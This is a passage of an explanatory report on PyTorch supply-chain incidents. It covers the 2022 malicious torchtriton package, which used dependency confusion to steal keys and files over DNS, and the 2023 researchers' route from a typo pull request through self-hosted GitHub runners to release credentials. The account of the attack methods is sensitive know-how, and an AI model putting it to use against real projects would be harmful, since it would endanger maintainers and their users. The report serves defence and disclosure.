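# PyTorch supply-chain compromises: the torchtriton package and the exposed GitHub runners

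## How PyTorch is built and delivered

PyTorch is an open-source software library for building, training and running machine-learning models, and one of the most popular of its kind. Programmers describe a model in Python, and PyTorch does the arithmetic, usually on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The source code is in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Most users install a finished package with one command, without ever looking at the source code, and run it with all the permissions of their own account.

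That habit exposes them to supply-chain attacks, which tamper with the parts, build or delivery of software that users trust. In the last week of December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public server under the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton, and people who installed PyTorch's test builds received it instead of the real one. In August 2023, two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, broke into machines that test PyTorch's code and from there obtained credentials they could have used to alter its releases. They reported the vulnerability to Meta and published their account in January 2024.

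### Who runs the project

Facebook, now Meta, developed PyTorch. In late 2022 Meta handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source software and runs PyTorch through the PyTorch Foundation, according to Paul Ducklin's article *PyTorch* for the security company Sophos. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) reports that it has 33 member organisations and that its testing infrastructure depends on engineers, hardware and expertise from Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It also has working groups for testing infrastructure and for security.

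Meta continued to receive PyTorch's security reports after it gave the project away. PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, the notice shipped with version 1.13.1 in December 2022, directs anyone who finds a vulnerability to the Facebook page for Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports. That explains why the 2023 report went to Meta. By version 2.6, in January 2025, the maintainers had opened a reporting channel on GitHub, but PyTorch's *Security Policy* still referred readers to Meta's page for the rules on disclosure and rewards.

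### What an intruder stands to gain

People who install PyTorch often have access to much else that a thief would want. According to Ducklin, a thief can expect to find cloud keys and access tokens in the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) on a developer's machine, along with the private keys the developer uses to log in to other servers. Many developers leave some of those private keys unencrypted so that their scripts can connect without a password. The machine may also hold private source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which can take months of work and a very large computing bill to produce.

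An intruder can also use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency or run other jobs at the owner's expense. Large training runs split the work on one model across many machines, and for speed, PyTorch's tools for this neither encrypt messages nor check who sent them. Anyone who can reach the network can run code on those machines, so PyTorch's maintainers warn users to keep this traffic on a trusted internal network. A single infected computer inside that network would defeat this precaution.

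### From pull request to merged code

To fix a bug in PyTorch, someone outside the project copies the repository to their own GitHub account (the copy is called a fork), edits it, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the change. PyTorch has to run the changed code to test it, so a stranger's code runs on a machine PyTorch uses, quite possibly before any maintainer has read it carefully.

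PyTorch organises this work with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), which is the automatic testing, building and publishing of code. A workflow is a file in the repository that defines one or more jobs and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or a scheduled time. A runner is the machine that carries out the jobs, one at a time. Because the workflow file is part of the repository, a pull request can propose changes to the testing instructions as well as to the code being tested.

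This stage relies on trusting whoever allows the tests to start. PyTorch's maintainers now require approval before workflows run on a pull request from a non-member. To keep approvals manageable, they readily give regular contributors write access to the repository. They wrote this policy down after both attacks. The setting was looser in 2023, and the researchers' attack depended on that.

The damage a hostile pull request can do depends on the runner. GitHub-hosted runners use Linux, Windows or macOS, and each run gets a fresh virtual machine. An intruder who takes over one of these machines finds only what the job put there and can't return to it after the run ends.

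A project can instead register its own machines, in its offices or in a rented cloud, as self-hosted runners, but it then has to secure them itself. An ephemeral runner takes one job, after which GitHub deregisters it and the project has to wipe or destroy the machine. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* recommends this type for fleets that grow and shrink with demand, but runners are non-ephemeral unless the owner chooses otherwise when registering them. A non-ephemeral runner goes on to the next job. If a hostile job leaves a program running in the background, that program can wait for later jobs, including ones unrelated to the pull request that brought it in.

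GitHub therefore advises that public repositories should "almost never" use self-hosted runners, because any user can open a pull request against such a repository. But it also suggests self-hosting for projects that need particular hardware, and PyTorch is public and needs a lot of it.

Much of PyTorch's code can only be tested on GPUs or other specialised machines, and GPUs differ by generation and maker. According to PyTorch's *Notice* of September 2026, its ready-made packages will continue to support NVIDIA cards from the Turing generation through Blackwell, but version 2.14 is the last to support three older generations. AMD cards and computers without a GPU need separate builds. A change can pass on one card and fail on another, so the project needs the actual cards, which are expensive to leave idle. The maintainers cite availability and efficient use of resources as reasons for still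 keeping some runners non-ephemeral.

Some jobs also need credentials, for instance to upload a finished package. GitHub Actions stores these as secrets, and a workflow can read one only if its file explicitly includes it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*. That protects less than it might seem to:

- Anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets stored for it. For a project that gives out write access as freely as PyTorch does, that is a lot of people.
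- A job on a self-hosted runner may leave its secrets in view of whoever already controls the machine. Some jobs pass them as part of a command, where another job on the same computer can see them.
- Most workflows also use a temporary access token that GitHub issues for the job. Depending on the settings, that token can allow its holder to change the repository.

GitHub does offer a stricter kind of storage, in which a named reviewer has to approve a job before it can read the secret.

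While the tests run, people review the change. A file of merge rules in the repository lists who may approve changes to which parts of the code. PyTorch's governance rules set fairly modest requirements for new maintainers of the build and testing code: at least six accepted changes to that code, one of them within the last six months, and the support of the current maintainers. New maintainers join the list through an ordinary pull request.

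Once the right person has approved a change, someone leaves a comment telling a bot to merge it. As PyTorch's *Bot commands* describes, this starts another round of tests. The bot checks the approvals against the merge rules and adds the change to the main branch, the shared version of the code that everything else is based on. Only the bot and the repository's administrators can add changes to that branch. The project therefore relies on the security of the bot's credentials as well as its reviewers' judgement, because anyone with those credentials can write to the main branch.

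### From merged code to a finished package

Users can build PyTorch from source, but few do. Version 2.6 contains about 900,000 lines of C++, which a compiler must translate into machine code, and the result depends on the processor, operating system and GPU. The PyTorch project compiles the code itself and publishes the output as wheels, the standard format for ready-built Python packages.

The build machine deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Reviewers read the source code, but hardly anyone reads the compiled files. An intruder on the build machine could insert something into those files that appears in no pull request, and so could anyone able to replace the files after the build.

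PyTorch mainly publishes stable releases and nightly builds. Nightly builds are made automatically each day from the newest code, for testers and people who want features early. For example, they supported version 13.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, before the stable release did. Nightly users are a small group but an attractive target for thieves, because they include developers of PyTorch and of products that rely on it, some of whom hold keys to their employers' servers.

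A stable PyTorch release takes weeks. *RELEASE.md*, the maintainers' guide to the process, lists a new version about every three months through 2025. The team creates a release branch, produces release candidates from it, adds late fixes, and promotes the last candidate to stable. The candidates go to a separate test channel where anyone can try them. For version 2.14, PyTorch stopped accepting new features on 7 August 2026 and planned the first candidate for the following week and the release for 2 September (PyTorch, 2026).

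Promoting a release mostly means moving files. An older copy of PyTorch's release guide describes a script that promotes the packages within the project's Amazon storage and then uploads the wheels to PyPI, the public package index. The upload cannot be redone, so the guide urges care. At this stage the project trusts whoever holds the upload credentials, and in 2023 its workflows' secrets included some of those credentials.

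### From the index to the user

A package index is a server that installers use to fetch packages by name. Python's public index is PyPI, the Python Package Index, where anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't taken. PyTorch publishes its main stable build on PyPI and its other builds on its own index.

PyTorch needs a second package index because it supports so many GPUs, and PyPI receives only one CUDA variant of each release. Under the plan in PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, that variant was the CUDA 13.0 build from version 2.12 onward, and people with older cards had to get a CUDA 12.6 build from PyTorch's own index. That index also hosts the nightly builds. Many users therefore have to point their installer somewhere other than PyPI, and how they do so affects their security.

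The usual installer is pip. Most packages come with a list of dependencies, which are other packages they need, and these have dependencies in turn. pip's *Dependency Resolution* illustrates the process with a package called tea, which needs hot-water, spoon and cup. To install tea, pip takes the most recent version, reads its list, and does the same for every package on it. If the newest version of cup is incompatible with the newest version of spoon, pip tries older versions of cup until one works. A user who requests one package may therefore install dozens, most of which they have never heard of.

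An ordinary entry in a dependency list gives a package's name and perhaps a range of versions, but not the index it should come from. That depends on the user's pip command. The `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with the given index, while `--extra-index-url` adds the given index to PyPI. When there is more than one index, pip checks them all, gives none priority, and picks the highest version number that meets the requirements. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats the two copies as interchangeable.

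Dependency confusion can occur when a public package has the same name as a private one. For example, a company might keep two packages, tea and spoon 2.0, on its own index, with tea depending on any version of spoon. If a stranger publishes spoon 3.0 on PyPI, a customer who installs tea using both indexes will get the stranger's spoon because its version number is higher. This doesn't require a fault in pip, which behaves as documented. Users can have pip check each file against a known fingerprint, but they have to supply the fingerprints, and a nightly build would need new ones every day.

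PyTorch's install commands from 2026 for its nightly and older-CUDA builds use `--index-url`. The PyTorch Foundation also hosts vLLM, a program for running language models, whose developers still use the additive option to fetch PyTorch's release candidates. They use a different installer, uv, and their instructions turn on its `unsafe-best-match` setting, which makes it compare versions across indexes as pip does.

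The two attacks happened at opposite ends of this path. The torchtriton package was uploaded to the package index, after PyTorch had finished its work, and whoever uploaded it needed no access to the project's code or machines. Stawinski and Khan got in through the build machine, using a pull request and a self-hosted runner that went on to run other jobs.

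## The malicious torchtriton package, December 2022

### A known weakness

Whoever uploaded torchtriton used dependency confusion, which had been public knowledge for almost two years. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had breached the internal systems of more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, by publishing packages with the same names as the companies' internal ones. According to MacRumors' *Researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021), he uploaded the packages to PyPI and to its JavaScript and Ruby counterparts, npm and RubyGems, and the companies' systems fetched them automatically. In *10th February 2021*, Willison (2021) noted that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties and warned Python developers that pip's `--extra-index-url` option leaves them exposed.

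The option has an entry, CVE-2018-20225, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. pip's developers added a warning about the option in version 21.1. However, the behaviour is reportedly intended, and users are responsible for using the option securely, according to the copy of the entry published by Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable Python packages.

In late 2022, PyTorch's instructions for installing a nightly build still used `--extra-index-url`. The nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index, and nobody had registered that name on PyPI.

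### One install, step by step

Triton is a compiler for GPU code, and torchtriton was PyTorch's own build of it for the forthcoming version 2.0. A Linux user who wanted to try that version in the last week of December would have run a command like `pip3 install --pre torch`, followed by `--extra-index-url` and the address of PyTorch's nightly index. The install then went roughly like this:

1. pip asks both indexes for torch. PyPI offers the stable version 1.13.1, and PyTorch's index offers 2.0.0.dev20221230, the build of 30 December. `--pre` allows test versions, so pip takes the higher number, as the user wanted.
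2. pip reads that build's dependency list and finds torchtriton, with one exact version required: 2.0.0+0d7e753227. The characters after the plus sign identify a particular build.
3. pip asks both indexes for torchtriton. PyTorch's index has the real file and PyPI has the fake.
4. pip discards files that don't fit the required version or the user's computer, then ranks the rest. It doesn't consider who published them.
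5. pip installs the file from PyPI.

In its advisory, PyTorch (2022) explained the last step by saying that PyPI "takes precedence", but pip has no such general rule. PyPA's documentation of pip's internals, *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)*, describes a single pool of files from every index.

The dates don't fit the usual alternative explanation, which is that the attacker chose a higher version number. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, by adamcysec, describes the fake as one version ahead of the real package, and LinuxSecurity gave its number as 3.0.0. But Safety's *Torchtriton*, a record of the PyPI project, dates version 3.0.0 to 30 December, five days after users were first exposed.

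The best evidence on the versions comes from *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th*, a Hacker News discussion that ivan_z2000 started on 1 January 2023. One commenter unpacked a nightly build and found the exact requirement in step 2. The commenter also reported that PyPI listed the malicious package under that same version, and that 3.0.0 was empty. If so, pip would have rejected 3.0.0 and had to choose between two files with the same version number.

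*pip install installing from extra-index-url first* (theherk, 2016), a bug report, suggests how pip breaks such a tie. The user complained that pip chose a higher version from a secondary index, but added that it followed the order of the indexes when he asked for an exact version. PyTorch's command used PyPI as the main index and PyTorch's own as the extra one, so that order would favour PyPI. However, this is one user's account of an old version of pip, and pip also ranks files by how well they suit the computer, which could have determined which package pip chose instead.

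The malicious package was installed because of how pip chooses versions, not because pip always gives PyPI priority. The attacker apparently needed only to match the legitimate package's version number, and PyTorch's phrase fairly describes how pip resolved the tie.

The longer version number is odd because PyPI doesn't allow plus signs in version numbers, according to *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024). Safety lists the earlier release as 2.0.0. The two accounts would be consistent if a release labelled 2.0.0 contained a file with the longer version in its name, but neither mentions such a file.

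### Timeline

All times are GMT.

- **21 December 2022:** Someone registers `h4ck.cfd`, the domain that later receives the stolen data.
- **25 December:** The period of exposure begins for people who install PyTorch's nightly build on Linux with pip. Stable releases are unaffected.
- **29 December:** The uploader reports the problem to Facebook, by their own account.
- **30 December, 08:38:** An empty torchtriton package replaces the malicious one as the latest version on PyPI.
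- **30 December, about 16:40:** PyTorch learns of the malicious package.
- **30 December, 22:49:** PyTorch's developers remove torchtriton from the source code's dependencies, according to a user in the PyTorch forum's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*.
- **31 December:** PyTorch publishes its warning.

Some reports give the time the package was discovered as the time it was uploaded. Pernet (2023) wrote in *Machine-Learning Python package compromised in supply chain attack* that it was uploaded at 16:40 on 30 December, which can't be right if users had been installing it since the 25th.

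The uploader probably published the empty package, although Ducklin credited PyTorch with it. The description on version 3.0.0 is the uploader's own, and PyTorch didn't know about the attack until eight hours later. Ducklin also wrote that nobody who installed torchtriton after 08:38 would receive the malware, but the empty package wouldn't have protected someone installing an affected nightly build if that build required the earlier version. Those users were at risk until PyTorch withdrew the builds or PyPI deleted the malicious file.

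### What the program took

The malicious package included a working copy of Triton and one extra program, also called `triton`. The extra program ran when code imported Triton, not when the package was installed, and PyTorch doesn't import Triton by default. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* therefore overstates the damage when it says everyone who downloaded the nightly build during those days infected their machine. But many people were trying the nightly builds specifically for the new compiler features that use Triton.

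Once running, the program collected:

- the computer's name, the user's name, the current folder and the addresses of the DNS servers in use (DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses);
- all environment variables, with any cloud keys and tokens in them;
- the system's lists of known hosts and of user accounts;
- the user's Git settings;
- the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other servers;
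- the first 1,000 files in the home directory.

The malware skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* wrongly includes password hashes in the stolen data. Ducklin points out that the account list, `/etc/passwd`, contains neither passwords nor their hashes.

Under these limits, the program could take at most about 100 MB from the home directory (1,000 files of just under 100,000 bytes each), plus the SSH folder. It sent the data disguised as DNS lookups. It compressed and encrypted the data, encoded it as letters and digits, split it into pieces and looked up each piece as if it were a server name ending in `h4ck.cfd`. Whoever runs a domain can choose the server that answers lookups for it, and so can read them. Many networks that restrict other outgoing traffic let DNS through.

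Moving 100 MB over DNS is slow. Each part of a server name can hold up to 63 characters, and a character drawn from 62 letters and digits carries just under 6 bits, so each part holds about 47 bytes. At one part per lookup, 100 MB would take about 2.1 million lookups. Using the longest names DNS allows would still take more than half a million. Compression would reduce both figures by an amount that depends on the files.

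A defender who counts DNS requests should notice one workstation making hundreds of thousands of them for long, random-looking names under a single domain. But a 3,000-byte private SSH key needs only about 60 lookups, which could easily pass for normal traffic. To catch those, a defender would have to search the DNS logs for the domain itself. Searching the program for the domain name wouldn't work, because the program's author had scrambled it there.

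Wiz counted over 3,000 downloads of the fake package before its removal, compared with roughly 1.5 million downloads of the main PyTorch package in the same period. The download count does not measure the number of victims, because automated systems also download packages and some people who installed this one never imported Triton.

### Research or theft?

A Twitter user called BadRequests claimed responsibility and apologised. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reprinted a statement in which the uploader said they were looking for companies vulnerable to dependency confusion. They said that in earlier research, a computer's name, user name and current folder had often not been enough to identify the company, so this time they collected more data, a choice they now called a "wrong decision". They said they had deleted all the data,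 had reported the problem to Facebook and other affected companies, and had offered Facebook the PyPI name but got no reply. They argued that a real criminal would have sold the data instead of filing bug reports.

Some of this is plausible. The PyPI description stated that the package was not the real torchtriton. Pernet suggests that the uploader wrote to Facebook because they didn't know PyTorch had moved to the Linux Foundation, but PyTorch's security notice still sent people to Facebook's bug bounty page.

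In a notice on `h4ck.cfd`, the uploader told victims that the program sent "metadata" such as the computer's name and current folder, but it also sent whole files, including private keys, which don't help identify a computer's owner. Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx said that taking SSH keys and environment variables is not acceptable for a researcher. Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion accepted that the motive wasn't malicious but thought the uploader had still crossed an ethical line. The program also tried to avoid detection, which an honest experiment has little need to do. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that it used known techniques for evading virtual machines, which analysts often use to study malware.

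PyTorch wrote that the program used "encrypted" DNS queries, while Ducklin called the data merely scrambled. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the program used AES-256-GCM, a strong standard cipher, but with a fixed key stored in the program itself. Anyone with a copy of the program could extract the key and decode any lookups they had recorded, whether at the victim's company, an internet provider or elsewhere along the route.

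According to Wiz, nobody has verified that the uploader deleted the data. Deleting it would not remove any copies other people had made in transit, so victims had to replace their keys whether or not they believed the apology.

### PyTorch's clean-up

PyTorch renamed the torchtriton dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. It withdrew the nightly builds that required the old package and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the old name. According to adamcysec, PyTorch couldn't publish the real package on PyPI because the file was too large.

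The withdrawal was incomplete at first. A commenter in ivan_z2000's thread could still download the 30 December build for computers without a GPU. Someone replying for PyTorch admitted the oversight and promised to remove those builds, but said the risk was small because that version installed torchtriton only if users requested an undocumented extra. The commenter also pointed out that companies might have kept copies of the fake package on their own servers.

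PyTorch published a one-line command that checks the installed package for the malicious file, and commands to uninstall the affected packages and clear pip's cache. Finding the file is good evidence of exposure, but not finding it proves little, especially if the user has already uninstalled the package. Stolen keys also remain usable after uninstalling, so Ducklin advised people who had used nightly builds over the holidays to consider replacing their SSH keys even without signs of infection.

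### Fixes to the installers

The new name and the placeholder solved the problem for one package, but pip still pools packages from all its indexes. Brabban confirmed in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* that the weakness persisted, and wrote that pip's maintainers had refused to change the behaviour.

Two months after the attack, *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) made the most direct attempt at a general fix. This formal proposal to Python's developers cited torchtriton and recommended that installers stop with an error when two indexes offer the same package name. Installation would continue only if the indexes published data confirming that both packages belong to the same project, or if the user had said which index to use. A stranger on PyPI couldn't fake the link, because the project's pages on both indexes would have to agree.

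This would have stopped the torchtriton attack. Anyone who registered the name on PyPI could still have blocked installations of PyTorch's nightly builds until someone resolved the clash, as Stufft acknowledges, but that would have been much less harmful than the theft of private keys.

Python's developers accepted the proposal only provisionally because it doesn't require installers to act on the data, according to the acceptance message in the *PEP 708* discussion thread. Before final approval, they wanted the feature working in PyPI, at least one other index, and pip, where it would initially be off by default. In February 2026 those conditions were still outstanding and the proposal was still provisional, so it didn't protect anyone using pip with its default settings.

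uv, a newer installer from the company Astral, does offer protection by default. It searches indexes in order, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the package. Astral's *Package indexes* gives torchtriton as an example of what this prevents. With PyTorch's index listed as an additional one, uv would have found the real torchtriton there and never considered the fake.

But PyTorch users have a particular reason to switch this protection off, because PyTorch's index also carries older copies of some common packages, such as numpy. If a project needs a newer numpy, uv finds the old one first and does not check PyPI, as arampatzis explains in *uv*. The suggested fix is `unsafe-best-match`, the setting in vLLM's instructions, which restores the original weakness.

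Another uv setting could have failed here, although it looks stricter. A user can tie torch to PyTorch's index and mark that index as explicit, so that uv uses it only for packages tied to it and gets everything else from PyPI. In December 2022, uv would have gotten torchtriton from PyPI unless the user knew about this dependency and tied it to PyTorch's index too.

pip already supported hash-checked installs, which rely on fingerprints from the user, in 2022, and they remain optional. They would have stopped the attack for anyone who had recorded the real file's fingerprint. Someone who recorded fingerprints during the week of the attack could have recorded the fake's fingerprint instead, and the check would then have approved it every time.

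The simplest protection, the `--index-url` option now in PyTorch's nightly instructions, was also available in 2022 and would have kept pip from finding the fake package. But with this option, PyTorch's index has to supply every other package the installation needs, which is more work for the people who run it.

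## How researchers reached PyTorch's release credentials, 2023

In the summer of 2023, about seven months after the torchtriton attack, researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan broke into PyTorch's machines and used them to obtain credentials for publishing PyTorch. They reported the problem to Meta on 9 August and published their account on 11 January 2024. Wiz (2024) lists the incident in its threat catalogue under the publication date.

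### Two earlier break-ins

Earlier in 2023 another researcher, Marcus Young, had run his own code on one of PyTorch's runners and received a $10,000 bounty for reporting it. He went no further than that machine, so he showed that an outsider could get in, but not how much damage an intruder could do from there.

In the summer of 2022, Khan and colleagues at the security company Praetorian used a self-hosted runner in a simulated attack on an organisation. A year later, he wondered whether fixing a typo in a public project would be enough to get onto its runners. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan describes trying this on GitHub itself. He targeted the public repository from which GitHub builds the images for its hosted runners. These images are virtual machine templates, and every job on a GitHub-hosted runner starts from one.

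According to *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, Khan and Stawinski's slides for a 2024 conference talk, Khan created a new account on 17 July 2023 and submitted his one-character correction on the 18th. GitHub's staff merged it on the 20th. On 21 July he sent a second pull request, which gave him control of several build machines. There he found a token that allowed changes to the repository, and administrator credentials for the private cloud that GitHub used to build its macOS images. He reported all this the next day.

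In principle, Khan could have tampered with the machines on which most GitHub Actions users test and build their software, though it is less clear whether a tampered image would have reached those users. Khan writes in *Welcome to my blog* (2023) that only GitHub knows whether the images from those machines went into production. GitHub rated the problem critical and paid him $20,000.

Khan then asked Stawinski, a colleague at Praetorian, to help him look for the same weakness elsewhere. Khan (2024) writes in *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview* that they worked in their spare time and signed a contract to share the bounties. They concentrated on organisations whose bounty programmes protect researchers from legal action, and PyTorch was one of their first targets. This places the PyTorch intrusion between 22 July and 9 August.

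The researchers could have targeted many projects other than PyTorch. In July 2023 Legit Security, which sells security products for software development, found self-hosted runners in 43,803 of the 3.1 million public repositories it checked, or 1.4%. Not all of those were vulnerable, but SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that the two researchers identified thousands that were. Legit Security names two other machine-learning projects among them, TensorFlow and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

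### GitHub's approval setting

Both of Khan's attacks relied on the GitHub setting that controls when workflows on pull requests need approval. In 2021, people were sending pull requests to public projects to mine cryptocurrency on the projects' runners, so GitHub (2021) began to hold back workflows on pull requests from first-time contributors until someone with write access approved them. Maintainers could not change this requirement until that July, when GitHub (2021) gave them more control over when approval was necessary.

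The default continued to require approval only for people who had never had a change merged into the repository, so one merged change, however small, removed the requirement. PyTorch apparently still used this default in 2023. The researchers looked through its public history and found that tests on some pull requests from previous contributors had started without approval.

In an August 2021 copy of its documentation, GitHub called abusive workflows "an annoyance for maintainers" and added that workflows from forks have no access to secrets. This is a fair description of cryptocurrency miners on GitHub-hosted machines, but it does not cover a stranger's job running on a machine that the project owns and will use again.

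In *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, a short comment on the researchers' account, Willison (2024) objected that maintainers who accept a newcomer's first contribution can easily miss that they may also be letting that person run code later without approval. Willison wanted GitHub to make this more obvious by offering an "approve this time only" button next to one that also covers future runs.

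Contributors stop needing approval to run workflows once a maintainer merges a change of theirs. Approving a run has no such lasting effect. When GitHub introduced the setting, it said that each approval covers only the current version of the pull request and that any update needs a new one. A warning would therefore be more useful next to the merge button. Willison's main point still holds, since a maintainer who accepts a spelling correction has little reason to suspect that the decision affects access to the build machines. Khan said much the same about the GitHub employees who had merged his typo fix, and insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

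### From a typo to the release credentials

At PyTorch, the researchers first submitted a correction to a typo in a documentation file. After a maintainer merged it, the default approval setting allowed the workflows on their next pull request to run without approval.

The researchers carried out the attack with their next pull request, which changed a workflow file so that the job would run on PyTorch's self-hosted runners. GitHub uses the pull request's version of the workflow file, so an outsider can choose which kind of machine runs the job. By default, any workflow in a repository, even one from a fork, can use the self-hosted runners attached to that repository. The researchers targeted three machines, two running Linux and one running Windows, and confirmed that they had full administrator rights on one of PyTorch's runners.

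So far they had achieved little more than Young. They could go further because the runners were non-ephemeral, which is the default. The researchers left a program running after their own job had finished and waited for PyTorch's other jobs to run there. Ephemeral runners would have made this harder, though Khan says he and Stawinski also found ways to exploit some of those.

Each later job used a temporary GitHub token, and the usual step for copying the code onto a machine leaves the token there until the job ends. PyTorch had given several workflows tokens with extensive write access, which the researchers could use to edit PyTorch's releases on GitHub and create branches in its repository. Maintainers can reduce these permissions in the workflow file, and a read-only token would have been of little use to the researchers. Each token expired when its job ended, but PyTorch typically ran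 more than ten workflows an hour, so the researchers could take another.

The researchers still didn't have the most valuable credentials, two long-lived access tokens belonging to bot accounts. A weekly PyTorch job used these tokens, but it ran on a GitHub-hosted runner that they did not control. Their temporary token could also start workflows, so they created a branch, changed code that the weekly job ran, and started the job on that branch. Their code then ran on a fresh GitHub machine with access to both bot tokens. GitHub doesn't allow temporary tokens to edit workflow files, but the researchers found a way around this.

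GitHub's stricter storage for secrets would have required a named reviewer to approve the job first, but the researchers faced no such check. They used a similar method to obtain the Amazon cloud keys of the account that uploaded PyTorch's releases. They could also have obtained other cloud keys and tokens, but they decided they had enough evidence and wrote their report.

The researchers had gone this far on purpose because companies had often responded vaguely to earlier reports about self-hosted runners, unable to tell what an intruder would gain from a test machine. The researchers also took steps to avoid notice, so the lack of signs of an earlier intruder is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

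### What they did and what they inferred

| Target | What the researchers did | What they thought an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's release page on GitHub | Added Stawinski's name to the title of version 2.0.1, then the latest release | Attach a malicious file and tell users to run it |
| The bots' access tokens | Confirmed access to over 93 repositories, many of them private, with administrator rights over several | Hide code in a repository that fewer people watch |
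| The main branch | Nothing | Have one bot propose a change, a second approve it and a third merge it |
| Amazon storage | Listed the files, found PyTorch releases, and confirmed that the keys allowed writing | Replace a release with a tampered copy |

They merged no malicious code, and no user received a tampered version of PyTorch from them.

The main branch is the least certain of the four. In January 2024 the researchers said they could "potentially" add code to it. By August, the Praetorian-hosted summary of their talk at the DEF CON security conference said without qualification that they "could contribute code directly". The earlier wording is safer because the researchers never tested whether the bots could approve and merge each other's changes, though existing pull requests suggested they could. Under PyTorch's merge rules, a bot that can approve a routine update might not be able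 to approve a change to the library itself.

The finding about the release page is solid, but most people install PyTorch with pip. A file that an intruder attached to a GitHub release would have reached only people who download from that page.

The Amazon storage could have mattered much more, depending on who downloads from it. The researchers confirmed that it held production releases, but did not know which download sources used them. According to PyTorch's older release guide, packages are promoted within the project's Amazon storage before they are uploaded to PyPI. If the researchers' keys opened the same storage, someone who replaced a file before that upload might have reached PyPI's users as well. Replacing it after the upload would have left the copy on PyPI unchanged, and could have harmed only people who got PyTorch from a source that used the storage directly. Nobody tested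 either route.

### Was it a "critical supply chain attack"?

The researchers called their account *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*. The word "critical" is reasonable, because they started with a public GitHub account and a spelling correction and ended with write access to files that PyTorch had built for release. An intruder with the same access could have tried to reach users in several independent ways.

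"Attack" is also accurate up to a point, since Stawinski and Khan took over real machines, copied working credentials, and changed the title of a real release. But a supply-chain attack reaches users, and the researchers stopped before changing any software. Their title suggests that they completed an attack they had only shown to be possible.

Other sources described the incident more cautiously. SecurityWeek wrote that the method "could have" led to a compromise. Wiz's catalogue lists the incident as research that ended in responsible disclosure. Larson (2024), in *New article*, a weekly report by the security developer-in-residence for the Python language, called it a "proof-of-concept attack". That is probably the best short description, because it conveys that the intrusion was real without implying that anyone installed a malicious PyTorch.

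### PyTorch's choices or GitHub's defaults?

The researchers put much of the blame on GitHub, whose security model they call "full of insecure defaults" in the summary of their DEF CON talk. Three of those defaults combined at PyTorch: a contributor with one merged change could run workflows without approval, any workflow could use a self-hosted runner, and the runner persisted between jobs. In their slides, the researchers describe the individual gaps as lapses in good practice that become dangerous in combination.

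GitHub's own mistake is the best argument for this view. From February to July 2023, the repository for its runner images used non-ephemeral runners with the default approval setting. If the people who run GitHub Actions left this combination in place, it seems unfair to expect volunteers and machine-learning engineers to recognise the danger.

GitHub's current documentation also suggests that the old instructions were inadequate. It warns that a malicious user could avoid the approval requirement by getting a fix for "a simple typo" accepted. It also explains that the approval settings exist to prevent unexpected use of computing resources on GitHub-hosted runners, and tells projects with self-hosted runners to take other precautions whichever setting they choose. The August 2021 copy has neither warning in its section on approvals, though the default setting has not changed.

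PyTorch's maintainers had been warned. According to Khan, GitHub had advised against using self-hosted runners for public repositories ever since it introduced them. The stricter approval setting had been available for about two years, and Khan calls it "a no-brainer" for any public repository with self-hosted runners. PyTorch had also received Young's report only months before, and the maintainers could have tightened the setting without knowing how far an intruder could get.

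The stricter setting makes more work for maintainers. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, a 2021 discussion among developers of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, one participant complained that it was tiring for large projects to "click every PR". Ralf, another developer, thought it "a very small price to pay for free CI". They were discussing only the rule for first-time contributors. Extending it to every outsider would mean many more approvals for PyTorch, which had about 3,500 contributors, and people who approve dozens of runs a day may stop reading them closely. Khan accepts that an attacker could still trick a maintainer into approving a run by hiding the malicious part in a large, legitimate-looking change, but considers this much less likely to succeed.

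PyTorch also had hardware needs to meet. Khan and Stawinski say in their slides that many AI projects use self-hosted runners for this reason, and that pressure to move fast leads their engineers to take shortcuts with security. They support this with a few case studies, including one in which they used the same typo trick at DeepSpeed to gain a foothold in Microsoft's internal network. The case studies show that PyTorch was not unusual, but they don't establish that AI projects are less secure than other projects.

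GitHub's defaults explain most of how the two researchers got onto PyTorch's machines, but much less of what they found there. PyTorch's maintainers decided how much access the bots' tokens gave, and they kept release credentials in the same repository that tested outsiders' code. The researchers' slides advise against mixing testing and publishing in this way. With narrower tokens and release keys stored separately, the same typo fix would still have let the researchers into a test machine, but they would probably have had little more to report than Young did.

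## PyTorch's response, and how its rules compare with later attacks

### The dispute with Meta

Stawinski and Khan reported the vulnerability on 9 August 2023, and Meta passed the report to a product team the next day. They asked for an update a month later, but Meta had none. On 16 October, Meta told them it considered the issue "mitigated". They disagreed the same day, asked again in November, and in December sent what they call a strongly worded message. Meta replied that it believed the problem was fixed and that only the bounty was delayed.

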